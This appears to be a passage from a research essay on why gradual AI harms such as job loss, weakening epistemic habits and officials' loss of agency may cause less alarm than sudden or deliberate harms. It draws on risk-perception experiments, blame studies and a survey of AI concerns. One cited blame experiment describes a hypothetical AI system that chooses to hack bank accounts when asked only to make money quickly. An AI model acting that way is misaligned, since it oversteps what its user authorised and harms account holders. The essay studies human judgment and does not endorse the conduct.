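An agency can weight an accident by *pNᵃ*, where *p* is the probability of the accident, *N* the number of deaths, and *a* the degree of aversion. Ten certain deaths and a one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths have the same expected toll, so they count equally if *a* is 1. If *a* is 1.2, the certain deaths count as 15.8 and the possible disaster as 25.1, so the agency would pay about 1.6 times as much to prevent the disaster.

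In *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, Rheinberger (2010) had participants evaluate prospects of between 1 and 100 deaths in two experimental tasks. Neither lay people nor hazard experts showed mortality risk aversion towards the larger accidents.

People are more afraid of an accident that kills 100 than one that kills 10, but when they have to choose, they can still treat 100 deaths as ten times as bad as 10. Extra aversion to large accidents would require concern to grow faster than the number of deaths, and in the fear experiments it grew much more slowly. When Galesic and Garcia-Retamero asked how many deaths would produce each level of fear, every step up the scale took between two and five times as many deaths as the step before.

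All the scenarios in the fear experiments also took place within one week. The experiments compared larger death tolls with smaller ones, whereas the psychometric scale for catastrophic potential rates whether a hazard kills many people at once or one at a time. Ratings on that scale were only weakly related to perceived risk. Lacking catastrophic potential may therefore reduce the perceived risk of slow AI harms less than the example of nuclear power suggests.

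### Judging misconduct that grows by small steps

Gradual change might cause less alarm because people fail to detect it, as in Gilbert's example of a refrigerator whose hum rises in pitch over several weeks. Or they may detect it but compare the present with a recent past that was nearly as bad.

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) was for years the most direct experimental support. Participants looked at pictures of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected someone else's estimate of the money inside. They earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved, but each approval had a 10 percent chance of being checked, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was badly wrong. The jar always held about $10. One group saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in the eleventh round. The other saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to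 $14. From then on, both groups saw the same inflated estimates.

In the first study, which had 76 participants, the gradual group approved 52 percent of these estimates and the abrupt group approved 24 percent. In a second study, with 74 participants, the rates were 43 and 12 percent. Participants in the second study then made their own estimates, which averaged $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the abrupt group. The slow rise may have changed how they perceived the amount in the jar.

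These results are now weak evidence. Max Bazerman reported in February 2025 that a direct replication of a representative study had not confirmed the findings. He posted the result on Many Co-Authors, a website about the origin of the data in papers that Francesca Gino co-wrote. Bazerman never had the raw data and no longer stands by the paper's claims.

Research on people's own dishonesty does not show how they judge gradual harm. Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes experiments by Welsh and colleagues in which small misdeeds led to larger ones. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports the opposite from four experiments, in which participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when they got the chance right away than when they had committed minor corruption first. Even if these results agreed, they would only show how people behave,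 and someone who slides into bribery might still be quick to condemn it in a city council.

### How unusual weather becomes normal

Better evidence of a moving standard of comparison comes from a study of comments about the weather. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts that mentioned the weather in each county and week, reasoning that people comment on weather they find unusual. Temperatures since the 1980s had changed more in some places and seasons than in others, so the researchers could test whether repeated exposure to unusual temperatures reduced the number of comments.

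People quickly came to comment less on unusual temperatures that kept recurring. In cold weather, temperatures 3°C below a county's 1981–1990 average for the same week attracted extra posts at first, but the extra posts disappeared where such temperatures had recurred for more than five years in a row. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving most weight to the more recent of those years. Comments on hot, humid weather faded even faster, though the estimates for heat are less precise.

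Moore and colleagues measured mood by the tone of posts that did not mention the weather, and it was still more negative after five to ten years of the same unusual temperatures. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* notes that research on suicide rates and emergency department visits has also found no adaptation to rising temperatures. People can therefore stop commenting on a harm that still hurts them.

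Posts are an imperfect measure of perception, because someone may notice a tenth bitter winter but have nothing new to say about it. Moore and colleagues also caution that their results apply to average temperatures, and that people may be slower to accept storms, floods and wildfires as normal.

Suppose the insurance office has 60 clerks and loses 2 a year for 20 years. In a simplified version of this moving baseline, the staff compare each year's number with the average from two to eight years earlier, weighting those years equally. Once the decline has lasted eight years, the baseline equals the number of clerks five years before, so the office seems 10 clerks short every year, even in the twentieth, when it has lost 40. If it lost all 40 at once, it would seem 40 short for two years, and the gap would then shrink to zero by the eighth year after the loss.

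The gaps add up to 200 over all the years in both cases. In this model, a slow loss attracts less attention only if people disregard small gaps. If they react only when the office seems more than 15 clerks short, they never react to the gradual loss but react to the sudden one for six years. Such a threshold is plausible for a busy newspaper or government, which can deal with only a few problems at a time. Getting used to fewer colleagues may take quite a different amount of time from getting used to colder winters.

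### Seeing a sudden change where there is none

The strongest experimental evidence on abruptness concerns how sudden a change looks. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 799 people a graph of eighty years of winters in a fictional town. Half saw the average temperature each winter, and the others saw only whether the local lake had frozen. The researchers matched the graphs so that the trend was gradual and equally strong in both kinds.

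People who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. A replication with 440 people found the same effect. An experiment with records from real lakes also found it, with ratings of 7.8 and 6.7.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues asked another 398 people whether they saw a point where the pattern changed sharply. There was no such point, but 73 percent of those with a lake graph said they saw one, compared with 56 percent of those with a temperature graph. Across both groups, people who saw a sudden change rated the impact of climate change at 7.6, and the rest rated it at 6.7. A statistical model designed to find change points optimally made the same mistake. A run of frozen winters followed by a run of unfrozen ones looks like a shift to new conditions, whereas a few warm years on a temperature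 graph look like ordinary variation.

People who saw a sudden change also rated the impact higher, but this is only a correlation. People who already take climate change seriously may be more likely to see a break in the graph. The wording of the labels also contributed. In a follow-up, "froze" and "did not freeze" seemed to have a stronger effect than neutral temperature labels, but only when the trend was unclear.

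These experiments suggest that a slow AI harm could look abrupt even if nothing sudden happened. A graph of the share of benefit decisions that officials overturn would probably show a long, uneven decline. A chart showing only whether officials overturned any decisions each month might show years of "yes" followed by years of "no", and readers could easily conclude that officials lost control at a particular time. The second chart would be accurate and probably more alarming, but it would mislead people about how fast the change happened.

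### Harm now and harm later

There is less evidence that immediacy affects risk perception than that abruptness does. Lay people feared nuclear power despite its delayed effects, which is a counterexample to Gilbert's view that evolution prepared people mainly for present dangers. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not isolate the effect of delay.

Writers on climate change often take for granted that immediacy matters. *Visual digital intermediaries and global climate communication* says that pictures of polar bears and empty Arctic landscapes make the problem seem remote, and that this remoteness is "broadly assumed" to weaken people's engagement. *Influence of climate change and accidents on perception differs among energy technologies* says that people struggle to put delayed consequences in context. That may well be true, but people who have trouble judging a delayed harm could overestimate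 it as easily as underestimate it.

Delay may affect urgency more than perceived risk. A homeowner can regard a flood expected in 2060 as a very serious risk and still repair the roof first, because there is time to deal with the flood later. If researchers asked people only which problem the government should tackle now, the answers would make the flood look like a minor worry.

Researchers could test the effects of timing, speed and concentration directly by varying the description of a single harm. For example, the loss of 500 office jobs could begin next month or in ten years, happen in one day or over five years, and be concentrated in one town or scattered across the country. Combining these options gives eight descriptions (2 × 2 × 2). If each respondent rated one, the average ratings would show how much each factor contributes to perceived risk.

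### Why a sudden loss can cost more than an equal slow one

Bodemer and colleagues argue that a rare event that kills many people at once does more damage to a population than the same number of deaths spread over time. They disagree with psychologists, who often call it a bias to fear such an event more than a steady hazard that kills as many people. Bodemer and colleagues call this kind of event a "dread risk", which is a narrower use of the term than the dimension of that name.

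Their simplest example has 40 people, ten in each of four age groups. At every step, the oldest die, the children become young adults, the other adults move up one age group, and each young adult has one child. In one version, a disaster kills five young adults at the first step. In the other, a disease kills one young adult at each of the first five steps. These rules give the following populations.

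| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the disaster | 35 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| With the disease | 39 | 37 | 35 | 33 | 31 | 30 |
| Difference | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Both populations end at 30, but the disaster takes away 20 more person-years than the slow harm, where a person-year is one person alive for one step. The disaster's victims die earlier on average, so they lose more years of life, and more of the children they would have had are never born.

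Bodemer and colleagues then ran three sets of larger simulations. One used groups of 160 people, another the US population of 2010, and the third a model from ecology in which 30 percent of a population of 100 died either at once or over ten years. In the ecological model, sudden deaths led to the loss of 906 more person-years over a century than gradual deaths if the population was growing, 355 more if it was stable and 137 more if it was shrinking. The difference was largest when the victims were children or young adults. In the groups of 160, it was smaller for older victims and sometimes reversed. The researchers do not claim that the pattern is universal.

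The same reasoning applies to jobs. Suppose that 100,000 jobs disappear at the start of the first month, or that 1,000 disappear at the start of each month for 100 months, and that nobody who loses a job finds another. The number of job-months lost over the 100 months is:

sudden: 100,000 × 100 = 10,000,000

gradual: 1,000 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 5,050,000

The sudden loss removes nearly twice as many job-months because the jobs disappear earlier, not because they disappear together. If all 100,000 jobs disappeared at the start of month 51, the loss would be 5,000,000 job-months, slightly less than for the gradual loss. The difference also depends on the period counted. Over 1,000 months, the totals would be 100 million and 95.05 million job-months, a difference of about 5 percent.

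Suddenness itself does more damage when people can find new work, because those who lose their jobs at the same time compete for the same vacancies. If other employers can hire 2,000 of these workers a month, the 1,000 people who lose their jobs each month in the gradual case find work within the month, and all the workers together spend 100,000 months out of work. After the sudden loss, the last workers find jobs after 50 months, and the total is 2.55 million months.

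It can therefore be reasonable to worry more about a sudden loss than about an equal loss that starts on the same day and builds up, but that is no reason to ignore the slow one. With no re-employment, a gradual loss of 198,000 jobs would eliminate as much work over the 100 months as a sudden loss of 100,000, and a gradual loss may continue after that. The calculations also do not show why people fear disasters, because Bodemer and colleagues simulated populations and did not measure fear. They describe their ideas about where the fear comes from as speculation.

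One advantage of a slow harm is that people can stop it partway. After ten months the gradual loss has removed 10,000 jobs, so a government that halted it then would save the other 90,000. But the government would first have to notice the loss, and by then losing 1,000 jobs a month might look normal.

### Blocks of job loss and shared AI systems

The table places the three harms by number of victims, speed and timing. Like the earlier placements, these are inferences.

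| | Job loss | Epistemic decline | Loss of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many harmed at once | low for unfilled vacancies, high for a closure | low | low |
| Abrupt change | low for unfilled vacancies, high for a closure | low | low |
| Happening now | mixed | mixed | mixed |

Job loss varies most because many jobs can visibly disappear at once. The insurance company could leave vacancies unfilled for ten years or close the whole office in a day, and either way end up with the same number of clerks. The closure would be a local event that affects many people on a particular date, like the large layoffs that can serve as warnings. In a small town, most of a clerk's friends might lose their jobs on the same day. If fear of losing a social circle extends to harms other than death, 100 jobs lost in one town should cause more alarm there than 10,000 lost one at a time across the country. This is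 uncertain, because the experiments that found the levelling off were about deaths, and distress over lost money kept rising with the amount.

Sudden harms can also become routine if they recur. If a company dismissed 5 percent of its clerks every January, the dismissals would probably shock the town at first, but the local paper might no longer report them by the sixth year.

Epistemic decline happens to one person at a time, over weeks or years. The decline has already begun for someone who has stopped checking an assistant's answers, but that person may not be harmed until an important answer is wrong. An assistant with millions of users could also cause sudden harm, because an update could make it give all of them the same false answer on the same day. The error would mislead only those who had gradually stopped checking.

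In the housing benefit office, each change is fairly abrupt for the officials, who arrive one Monday to find that the new system drafts their decisions. Applicants see no change, because the letters look the same. A wrongly refused applicant is harmed immediately, but the council's inability to understand its own rules may not matter until it tries to change them years later.

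## Intention and moral wrongdoing as causes of alarm

Nobody in the insurance office or the housing benefit office meant to hurt anyone. If Gilbert is right that people respond most to intentional and immoral threats, this should make the slow AI harms less alarming. Intention and immorality often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A landlord who ignores a faulty boiler does not mean to poison the tenants, yet is to blame if it leaks. A surgeon who amputates an infected leg injures the patient deliberately, and nobody thinks it wrong.

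*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general account of blame that includes negligence, the Path Model of Malle and colleagues. In this model, people judge whether someone caused a harm and whether that person intended it. Blame for an intended harm depends on the person's reasons, while blame for an unintended one depends on whether the person had an obligation to prevent it and was able to do so. The landlord had the duty and the means to repair the boiler.

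### Why an intended harm seems larger

Stronger alarm at an intended harm can be reasonable, because someone who does harm on purpose may do it again. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, explain that people infer intentions and motives to judge character, which helps them predict behaviour in other situations. Even a harmless act can affect that judgement. In one study cited there, participants thought worse of a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with the executive's own likeness than of one who asked for a cash bonus, although the participants considered neither request wrong.

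People also overestimate damage that has already happened when they think it was deliberate, which future danger cannot explain. Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske tested for this effect in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, and Moyer describes one of their experiments in *A Blame Bias Distorts Our Judgment*. Participants estimated the total damage from a diversion of water. The true total was $2,862. Those who thought the diversion was an accident estimated $2,753 on average, while those who thought it was deliberate estimated $5,120, which is 79 percent too high. The exaggeration persisted when participants had an incentive to be accurate. It seemed to come from a wish to blame someone, since a larger loss justifies more blame.

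Good intentions can make an act seem less harmful. In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, participants rated the harm of an act at 4.49 on average if the person meant badly, 2.99 if they read nothing about intent, and 2.32 if the person meant well. Harms from AI assistants and faster benefit decisions may likewise seem smaller because people introduce these systems to help.

Legal training does not remove the effect of intention. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared judges and attorneys with people who had no legal training. All three groups rated intentional harms as more severe than accidental ones, although the researchers had matched the range of harms. The judges and attorneys rated accidental harms as less severe than the lay participants did, so they may also be less alarmed by a harm that nobody intended.

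Intention can also affect what people want done about a risk without affecting how large they think it is. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman had 3,000 Americans compare pairs drawn from 100 life-threatening risks and choose, for example, which killed more people, which was more unfair to its victims, or which the federal government should spend more to reduce. Terrorism ranked only 51st for deaths, near bicycle accidents and tornadoes, but second for unfairness and third for priority. Across all 100 risks, unfairness predicted priority far better than perceived harm did (coefficients of 0.41 and 0.11).

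Friedman's results and those of Ames and Fiske are compatible. Pairwise comparisons show only how people rank risks, so respondents could have greatly overestimated deaths from terrorism and still placed it 51st. Unfairness also covers more than intention, since respondents justified their answers by citing victims' lack of control and extreme suffering as well as deliberate harm. Friedman left out economic risks such as job loss, but if the pattern extends to job loss, people might give it high priority because they see it as unfair, even if they don't think the harm is especially large.

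### Morality and dread in 24 societal risks

The usual psychometric questionnaire has no scale for whether a hazard involves wrongdoing. Bassarak, Pfister and Böhm (2017), in *Dispute and morality in the perception of societal risks*, added such scales. They had 418 members of the public, recruited as a household sample, and 88 students evaluate 24 societal risks on 23 scales. These were meant to measure four things:

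- *Dread* and *unknown risk*, as in earlier studies.
- *Morality*, meaning how reprehensible people find the risk.
- *Disputed risk*, meaning that scientists disagree about the evidence and the public debate is highly controversial.

A principal components analysis produced three dimensions instead of four: disputed risk, unknown risk, and one that combined morality and dread. People apparently tend to find the societal risks they dread reprehensible too.

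Respondents also rated the overall riskiness of each item. Morality and dread both strongly predicted these ratings, and each explained some variation that the other did not. Disputed risk and unknown risk added little. The results were the same in both samples.

It may seem odd that two qualities can share a dimension and still make separate contributions. With standardised ratings, the weight of dread (*D*) in predicting riskiness (*R*), when morality (*M*) is also in the model, is

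*β*ᴰ = (*r*ᴰᴿ − *r*ᴰᴹ*r*ᴹᴿ) / (1 − *r*ᴰᴹ²)

where each *r* is the correlation between two of the three. As an invented example, suppose that dread and morality each correlate at 0.7 with riskiness and at 0.6 with each other. Each then has a weight of 0.44, and together they explain 61 percent of the variance in riskiness, compared with 49 percent for either alone. If they correlated at 0.9 with each other, the two together would explain only 52 percent, and measuring both would hardly be worthwhile. Bassarak and colleagues' results resemble the first case more than the second.

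The study is the best evidence that moral violation belongs on the list of qualities that raise perceived risk, but it cannot show the direction of the effect, because people who already consider a risk large may condemn it more strongly. The weak result for disputed risk also gives some reason to doubt that arguments between economists will make people more worried about job loss. But Kasperson and colleagues expected disputes to increase concern mainly about risks people already fear, and an analysis of many risks together could miss such an effect.

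### Human causes and natural causes

Böhm and Pfister had earlier proposed, in *Consequences, morality, and time in environmental risk evaluation*, that people evaluate a risk both by its consequences and by whether it violates moral values, and that each evaluation leads to its own emotions and actions. For instance, someone might move house out of fear of a flood and also join a protest out of anger at the company that drained the marsh.

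Their later experiment, *The perceiver's social role and a risk's causal structure* (2015), tested this with 270 participants. The scenarios described environmental risks from human activity that endangered only nature, risks from human activity that could harm people, and natural risks that could harm people. Participants answered as a mayor, an expectant parent or an environmental activist. They rated how immoral and risky each event was, and reported what they felt and what they would want to do.

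Risks caused by people led to more blame, more intense outrage and a stronger tendency towards aggression than natural risks. The participant's role mattered less. The emotions fully accounted for the link between a moral focus and participants' preferred actions, which suggests that moral disapproval leads to action only if it comes with emotion. But concern about consequences was generally stronger than moral concern and depended less on whether people had caused the risk, so a harm can still worry people when no one is to blame.

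People cause all three slow AI harms, whether or not anyone intends them. But people have to recognise this human cause for it to affect their reaction. A clerk who thinks of automation as something that happens to offices, like the weather, may react to job loss as participants reacted to the natural risks.

### Outrage at an algorithm and at a person

The immediate cause of an AI harm is often a system that people do not think has motives. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies on this. In the basic design, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the screener of its job applications rated women lower. Half of the participants read that the screener was an algorithm, and the other half read that it was a human resources specialist.

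| Participants | Rating | Algorithm | Person | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 Americans | Outrage (0–100) | 61.1 | 73.4 | 0.42 |
| 155 Norwegian technology workers | Outrage (1–7) | 6.16 | 6.60 | 0.34 |
| 783 Americans and Canadians, in four groups | Outrage (1–7) | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.28 |
| 225 American and Canadian men | Company's legal liability (0–100) | 49.1 | 66.6 | 0.61 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. In the first row, the difference is 12.3 points and the spread is about 29, so *d* is 0.42. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the version with a person would be more outraged than a random reader of the version with an algorithm about 62 percent of the time. The difference is modest, and readers of the algorithm version were still quite outraged, with an average rating of 61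 out of 100.

Bigman and colleagues think motive explains the difference in outrage. Participants considered the algorithm less prejudiced than the specialist, and this statistically accounted for the difference. In a more direct test, they varied who had written the algorithm but kept the discrimination identical in every condition. Outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7 when the programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, almost the same as for a human screener (5.85). It fell to 4.96 when the programmers' company was run by women and treated everyone equally.

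Describing the algorithm as having humanlike tastes and opinions also made it seem more prejudiced, but did not increase outrage. Motive is therefore probably only part of the explanation. Lack of technical knowledge is an unlikely alternative explanation, because the difference in outrage was larger among the Norwegian workers who said they knew more about AI.

In two of the studies, the difference in outrage was not statistically significant in the first sample, so the researchers recruited more participants, registering the extra recruitment in advance. Five further studies found the effect, with sizes from 0.26 to 0.80. The explanation is less certain, because *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants who judged an algorithm to be more motivated by sexism than a person who did the same thing. Bigman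 worked on both projects, so the conflict is unlikely to come from a rivalry between research groups.

Bigman and colleagues also measured 458 participants' outrage at the company before and after telling them about the discrimination. Before the news, outrage was higher at a company that used an algorithm for screening (23.6 out of 100) than at one that used a person (11.4). Afterwards it rose to 64.5 and 60.2 respectively, which was not a statistically significant difference. Some people evidently object to the use of an algorithm in itself, so learning that an AI system assesses housing benefit claims might cause mild outrage even if the system made no mistakes.

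### Losing a job to a machine or to another person

Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, compared replacement by machines, robots or software with replacement by another person. When other workers lose their jobs, people tend to prefer that new employees replace them, but they would rather lose their own job to a machine.

The researchers explain the reversal by how much each kind of replacement threatens a person's sense of self. A clerk whose employer hires someone else may feel that the other person was better, whereas few people compare their worth with software's. But participants also associated replacement by robots with a greater threat to their economic future. Replacement by AI may therefore feel less insulting but more dangerous, which could cause a lot of worry without much anger at anyone.

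Fuchs suggests, in a news release from the Technical University of Munich (2019), that employee representatives may react less strongly to job losses from automation than to those from outsourcing. This is a conjecture, and the first half of the reversal, in which people prefer other workers to be replaced by humans rather than robots, points the other way because representatives are concerned with other people's jobs. The clerks in the insurance office are in a different position because nobody is replacing them personally, and a job seeker who never sees a vacancy also has no replacement to resent.

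### Blame when people and AI act together

People blame AI systems for harm, but less than they blame a human who makes the same choice. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked participants to rate blame in a story where an AI system hacks bank accounts. When the user had told the system to do so, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the system's at 47. When the user had only asked it to make money quickly and the system chose the method, they rated the user's blame at 50 and the system's at 74. When the roles were swapped, and a person given the same vague instruction by an AI system decided to hack the accounts, the person's blame averaged 94.

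Working with AI may increase the blame a human receives. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that after a morally bad outcome, people held a human who had worked with an AI system more responsible than one who had worked with another human. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants punished selfish decisions equally whether the advice had come from an AI system or a person. When the decision-maker followed the advice, they attributed more responsibility to human advisers than to AI advisers. Blaming an AI system might therefore do little to help an official who approved its bad recommendation.

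The victim can also end up with some of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of unintended harm, including data loss and a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked the participants to divide the fault again. Some of the system's share went to its user or to the victim in 27 to 73 percent of the relevant judgments, depending on how the researchers counted. This range is too wide to show how common the shift is, but the study does show that blame taken off an AI system does not automatically go to the company that deployed it.

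These experiments measured blame or responsibility, not how risky participants thought AI was. Their scenarios also had a clear bad outcome, which a slow harm may lack.

### Who could be blamed for the three harms

The table places different versions of the three harms on intention and wrongdoing. The placements are inferences.

| Version of the harm | Intention | Visible wrongdoing | Likely target of blame |
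|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss through announced cuts | mixed | mixed | the employer |
| Job loss through unfilled vacancies | low | low | nobody, or the job seeker |
| Epistemic decline through deliberate deception | high | high | the deceiver |
| Epistemic decline through reliance on an assistant | low | low | the user |
| Loss of agency | low | low | the official, or nobody |

An employer who announces cuts has made a decision on a particular date and can explain or defend it. The employer intends the dismissals, though usually not the hardship that follows. Whether people see wrongdoing probably depends on circumstances such as a broken promise or a large bonus for the directors. The manager of the insurance office also makes decisions, but each one is about a single vacant job, and leaving it unfilled breaks no promise to anyone. Job seekers who keep getting turned down may blame themselves,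 or hear from relatives that they are not trying hard enough.

Epistemic decline divides most sharply into intentional and unintentional forms. Someone who makes a fake video of a politician intends to deceive, and the deceived voters can be angry at that person. When a person gradually stops checking an assistant's answers, nobody has lied, and if a wrong answer later causes trouble, others may well blame the user for not checking. The two forms can reinforce each other, since people who check less are easier to deceive, but only the deception is likely to cause outrage.

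Loss of agency usually involves neither intent nor a broken rule. The Path Model helps explain why even negligence is hard to find. When the housing benefit office first let an AI system sort applications, its managers could easily have stopped using it, but sorting did so little harm that they had no clear obligation to. By the time the system was proposing the rules, the councillors had a strong obligation to intervene but no longer understood enough to do it well. Because the obligation to intervene grows as the capacity to do so shrinks, there may never be a moment when one person clearly has both.

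The official who signs decisions without reading them is a partial exception. If the office requires officials to read every file, signing unread ones is a breach of duty, and an angry applicant would have someone to blame. Such a requirement could make loss of agency more visible as a moral problem. It could also make the problem look like one official's laziness when the workload leaves nobody time to read.

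### AI companies as wrongdoers

One objection is that these placements are based on the wrong potential culprits. The clerk's manager and the benefit official may be innocent, but the companies that build AI systems are few, rich and well known. If people hold those companies responsible, all three slow harms could acquire both missing cues.

Carro and Lagnado provide some support. They added the AI system's developer to the hacking story. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In another, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions and blamed it about equally in each, although it was far removed from the theft. Adding the developer also reduced the blame and causal responsibility that participants assigned to a user who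 had only asked for money, but hardly changed their judgments of the AI system.

People may call a harm intentional even if the company that caused it didn't want it to happen. *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios* describes the Knobe effect, in which most people said a side effect was intentional when it harmed the environment but unintentional when it helped. People could also judge widespread job loss to be intentional if an AI company predicted it and continued anyway. However, the researchers suspect that the finding depends on the particular story, so it may not apply to every foreseen harm.

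Public accusations against AI companies already concern motives as well as danger. Jacob Coxon, for example, charged that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about winning a race than about safety. The result for algorithms with sexist programmers suggests why such a charge could be effective: information about a maker's character can increase outrage at what the product does.

Other evidence is less favourable to the objection. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment based on real AI failures in which describing a moral violation made people see more wrongdoing by the AI system but not by the organisation, programmers or users behind it. They also cite research in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, but were also more suspicious of injured people. The developer in the hacking story had neglected a specific safety test before a specific crime, but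 it is harder to name the test an AI company should have run before the insurance office stopped filling vacancies.

The objection is probably strongest for epistemic decline. The company that makes an assistant deals directly with its users, and it could study whether they stop checking answers. If it found that they did, hid the result and made the assistant sound more confident, people could react to its motive and its breach of duty. For job loss, the insurance company's decision comes between the AI company and the clerk, and people may blame whichever company they already dislike. For loss of agency, the AI company can reply that an elected council bought the system and approved every change to the rules.

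## Predictions compared with what people say they fear

The table shows where job loss, epistemic decline and loss of agency fall on each quality and alarm cue. "High" means a harm clearly has the quality or cue. Where a sudden or deliberate form of a harm falls in a different place from the slow form, its placement follows in brackets.

| Group | Quality or cue | Job loss | Epistemic decline | Loss of agency |
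|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread risk | Felt dread | mixed | low | low |
| Dread risk | Fatality | low | low | low |
| Dread risk | Involuntary exposure | high | low | high |
| Dread risk | Lack of control | mixed | mixed | high |
| Dread risk | Unfair distribution | high | low | mixed |
| Dread risk | Threat to future generations | mixed | mixed | high |
| Dread risk | Hard to reduce | mixed | mixed | high |
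| Dread risk | Increasing | high | mixed | mixed |
| Dread risk | Many harmed at once | low (closure: high) | low | low |
| Unknown risk | Not observable | mixed | high | high |
| Unknown risk | Unknown to those exposed | mixed | high | high |
| Unknown risk | Unknown to science | high | high | high |
| Unknown risk | New | mixed | mixed | high |
| Unknown risk | Delayed in effect | high | high | high |
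| Alarm cue | Intentional | low (announced cuts: mixed) | low (deception: high) | low |
| Alarm cue | Immoral | low (announced cuts: mixed) | low (deception: high) | low |
| Alarm cue | Immediate | mixed | mixed | mixed |
| Alarm cue | Abrupt | low (closure: high) | low | low |

The qualities do not all count equally, so a useful prediction has to specify which matter most. Loss of agency is high on nine of the 18 rows, job loss on five and epistemic decline on four, so if every row counted equally, people would worry most about loss of agency. But five of its nine high rows concern unknown risk, and among the Italian workers, unfamiliarity with generative AI had almost no relationship to its perceived risk.

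### What dread, intention and immediacy predict

If dread determines how much people worry about an AI risk, they should worry most about superintelligence and autonomous weapons, which could kill many people and might be impossible to stop. Gradual harms should rank well below these because they kill nobody.

If intention determines how much people fear a harm, deception and surveillance should rank first, because in both someone uses AI against other people on purpose. Deliberate misinformation should worry people much more than careless, low-quality content, and loss of agency should rank near the bottom.

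If immediacy determines how much people worry about a harm, they should worry most about what they already encounter, including scams, fake videos and low-quality content, and least about superintelligence. The slow harms should fall in between, because they have begun but are far from their full extent.

Many concerns fit more than one prediction. Scams are both deliberate and present, so a high rating for them would not show whether intention or immediacy was responsible. Superintelligence and low-quality content are more informative because each comes out on top under only one prediction, superintelligence under dread and low-quality content under immediacy.

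### Sixteen concerns in order

Travis M., in *Study Report*, describes an October 2025 survey for the website Clearer Thinking, in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The concerns appeared one at a time, in random order. The table lists them in order of average rating. The last two columns are inferences from the definitions that participants read.

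| Rank | Concern | Harm on purpose | Already common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | yes | yes |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation of individuals | yes | yes |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | yes | partly |
| 4 | Elimination of jobs | partly | partly |
| 5 | Concentration of power | partly | partly |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons ("slaughterbots") | yes | partly |
| 7 | Ceding more and more control to AI | no | partly |
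| 8 | Ideological bias | partly | yes |
| 9 | Plagiarism of human work | partly | yes |
| 10 | Bias and discrimination | no | yes |
| 11 | Inequality | no | partly |
| 12 | People using AI secretly | yes | yes |
| 13 | Superintelligence | no | no |
| 14 | Low-quality AI content | no | yes |
| 15 | Relationships with AI | no | yes |
| 16 | Suffering of AI systems | no | no |

The order fits the intention prediction best. The five deliberate harms have an average rank of 4.8, the partly deliberate ones 6.5 and the rest 12.3. Five concerns drawn at random from the 16 would have an average rank of 4.8 or better only about 2 percent of the time. That figure overstates the strength of the pattern, because anyone who classifies the concerns after seeing the order can easily favour one explanation. Independent coders who did not know the results would provide a fairer test.

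Immediacy predicts concern less well. The eight concerns that are already common have an average rank of 8.9, slightly worse than the 8.5 expected by chance, although the two that are not yet present, superintelligence and AI suffering, did rank near the bottom. The prediction based on dread fits superintelligence poorly and autonomous weapons only moderately well. AI suffering, which nobody can observe and scientists do not understand, ranked last by a clear margin, so being unknown was not enough to cause concern either. Participants may have cared less about a harm to machines than about harms to people.

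Intention cannot be the whole explanation. A student who passes off an AI-written essay as original work deceives the teacher on purpose, yet secret use of AI came only twelfth, probably because most people consider the damage small.

Misinformation ranked first and low-quality content fourteenth, although both are bad material that AI produces. Immediacy cannot explain the gap, because both are already common. We would expect this gap if people react to an intention to deceive.

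However, the comparison between misinformation and low-quality content is not a controlled test. The definition of misinformation included damage to public trust and democracy, whereas the definition of low-quality content described people finding poor articles, art or videos when they wanted good ones, so participants may have been responding to the size of the harm. A controlled experiment would show all participants the same false article with the same number of readers, and tell half the participants that the publisher knew it was false and the other half that the publisher had not checked.

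The exact ranks are also somewhat uncertain. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control scored clearly higher than the bottom twelve concerns, but the 95 percent confidence interval for job loss overlapped with that of at least one of those twelve. The intervals for many neighbouring concerns further down also overlapped, so the difference between sixth and seventh place may mean nothing. All the concerns except AI suffering averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), so even superintelligence worried people to some extent.

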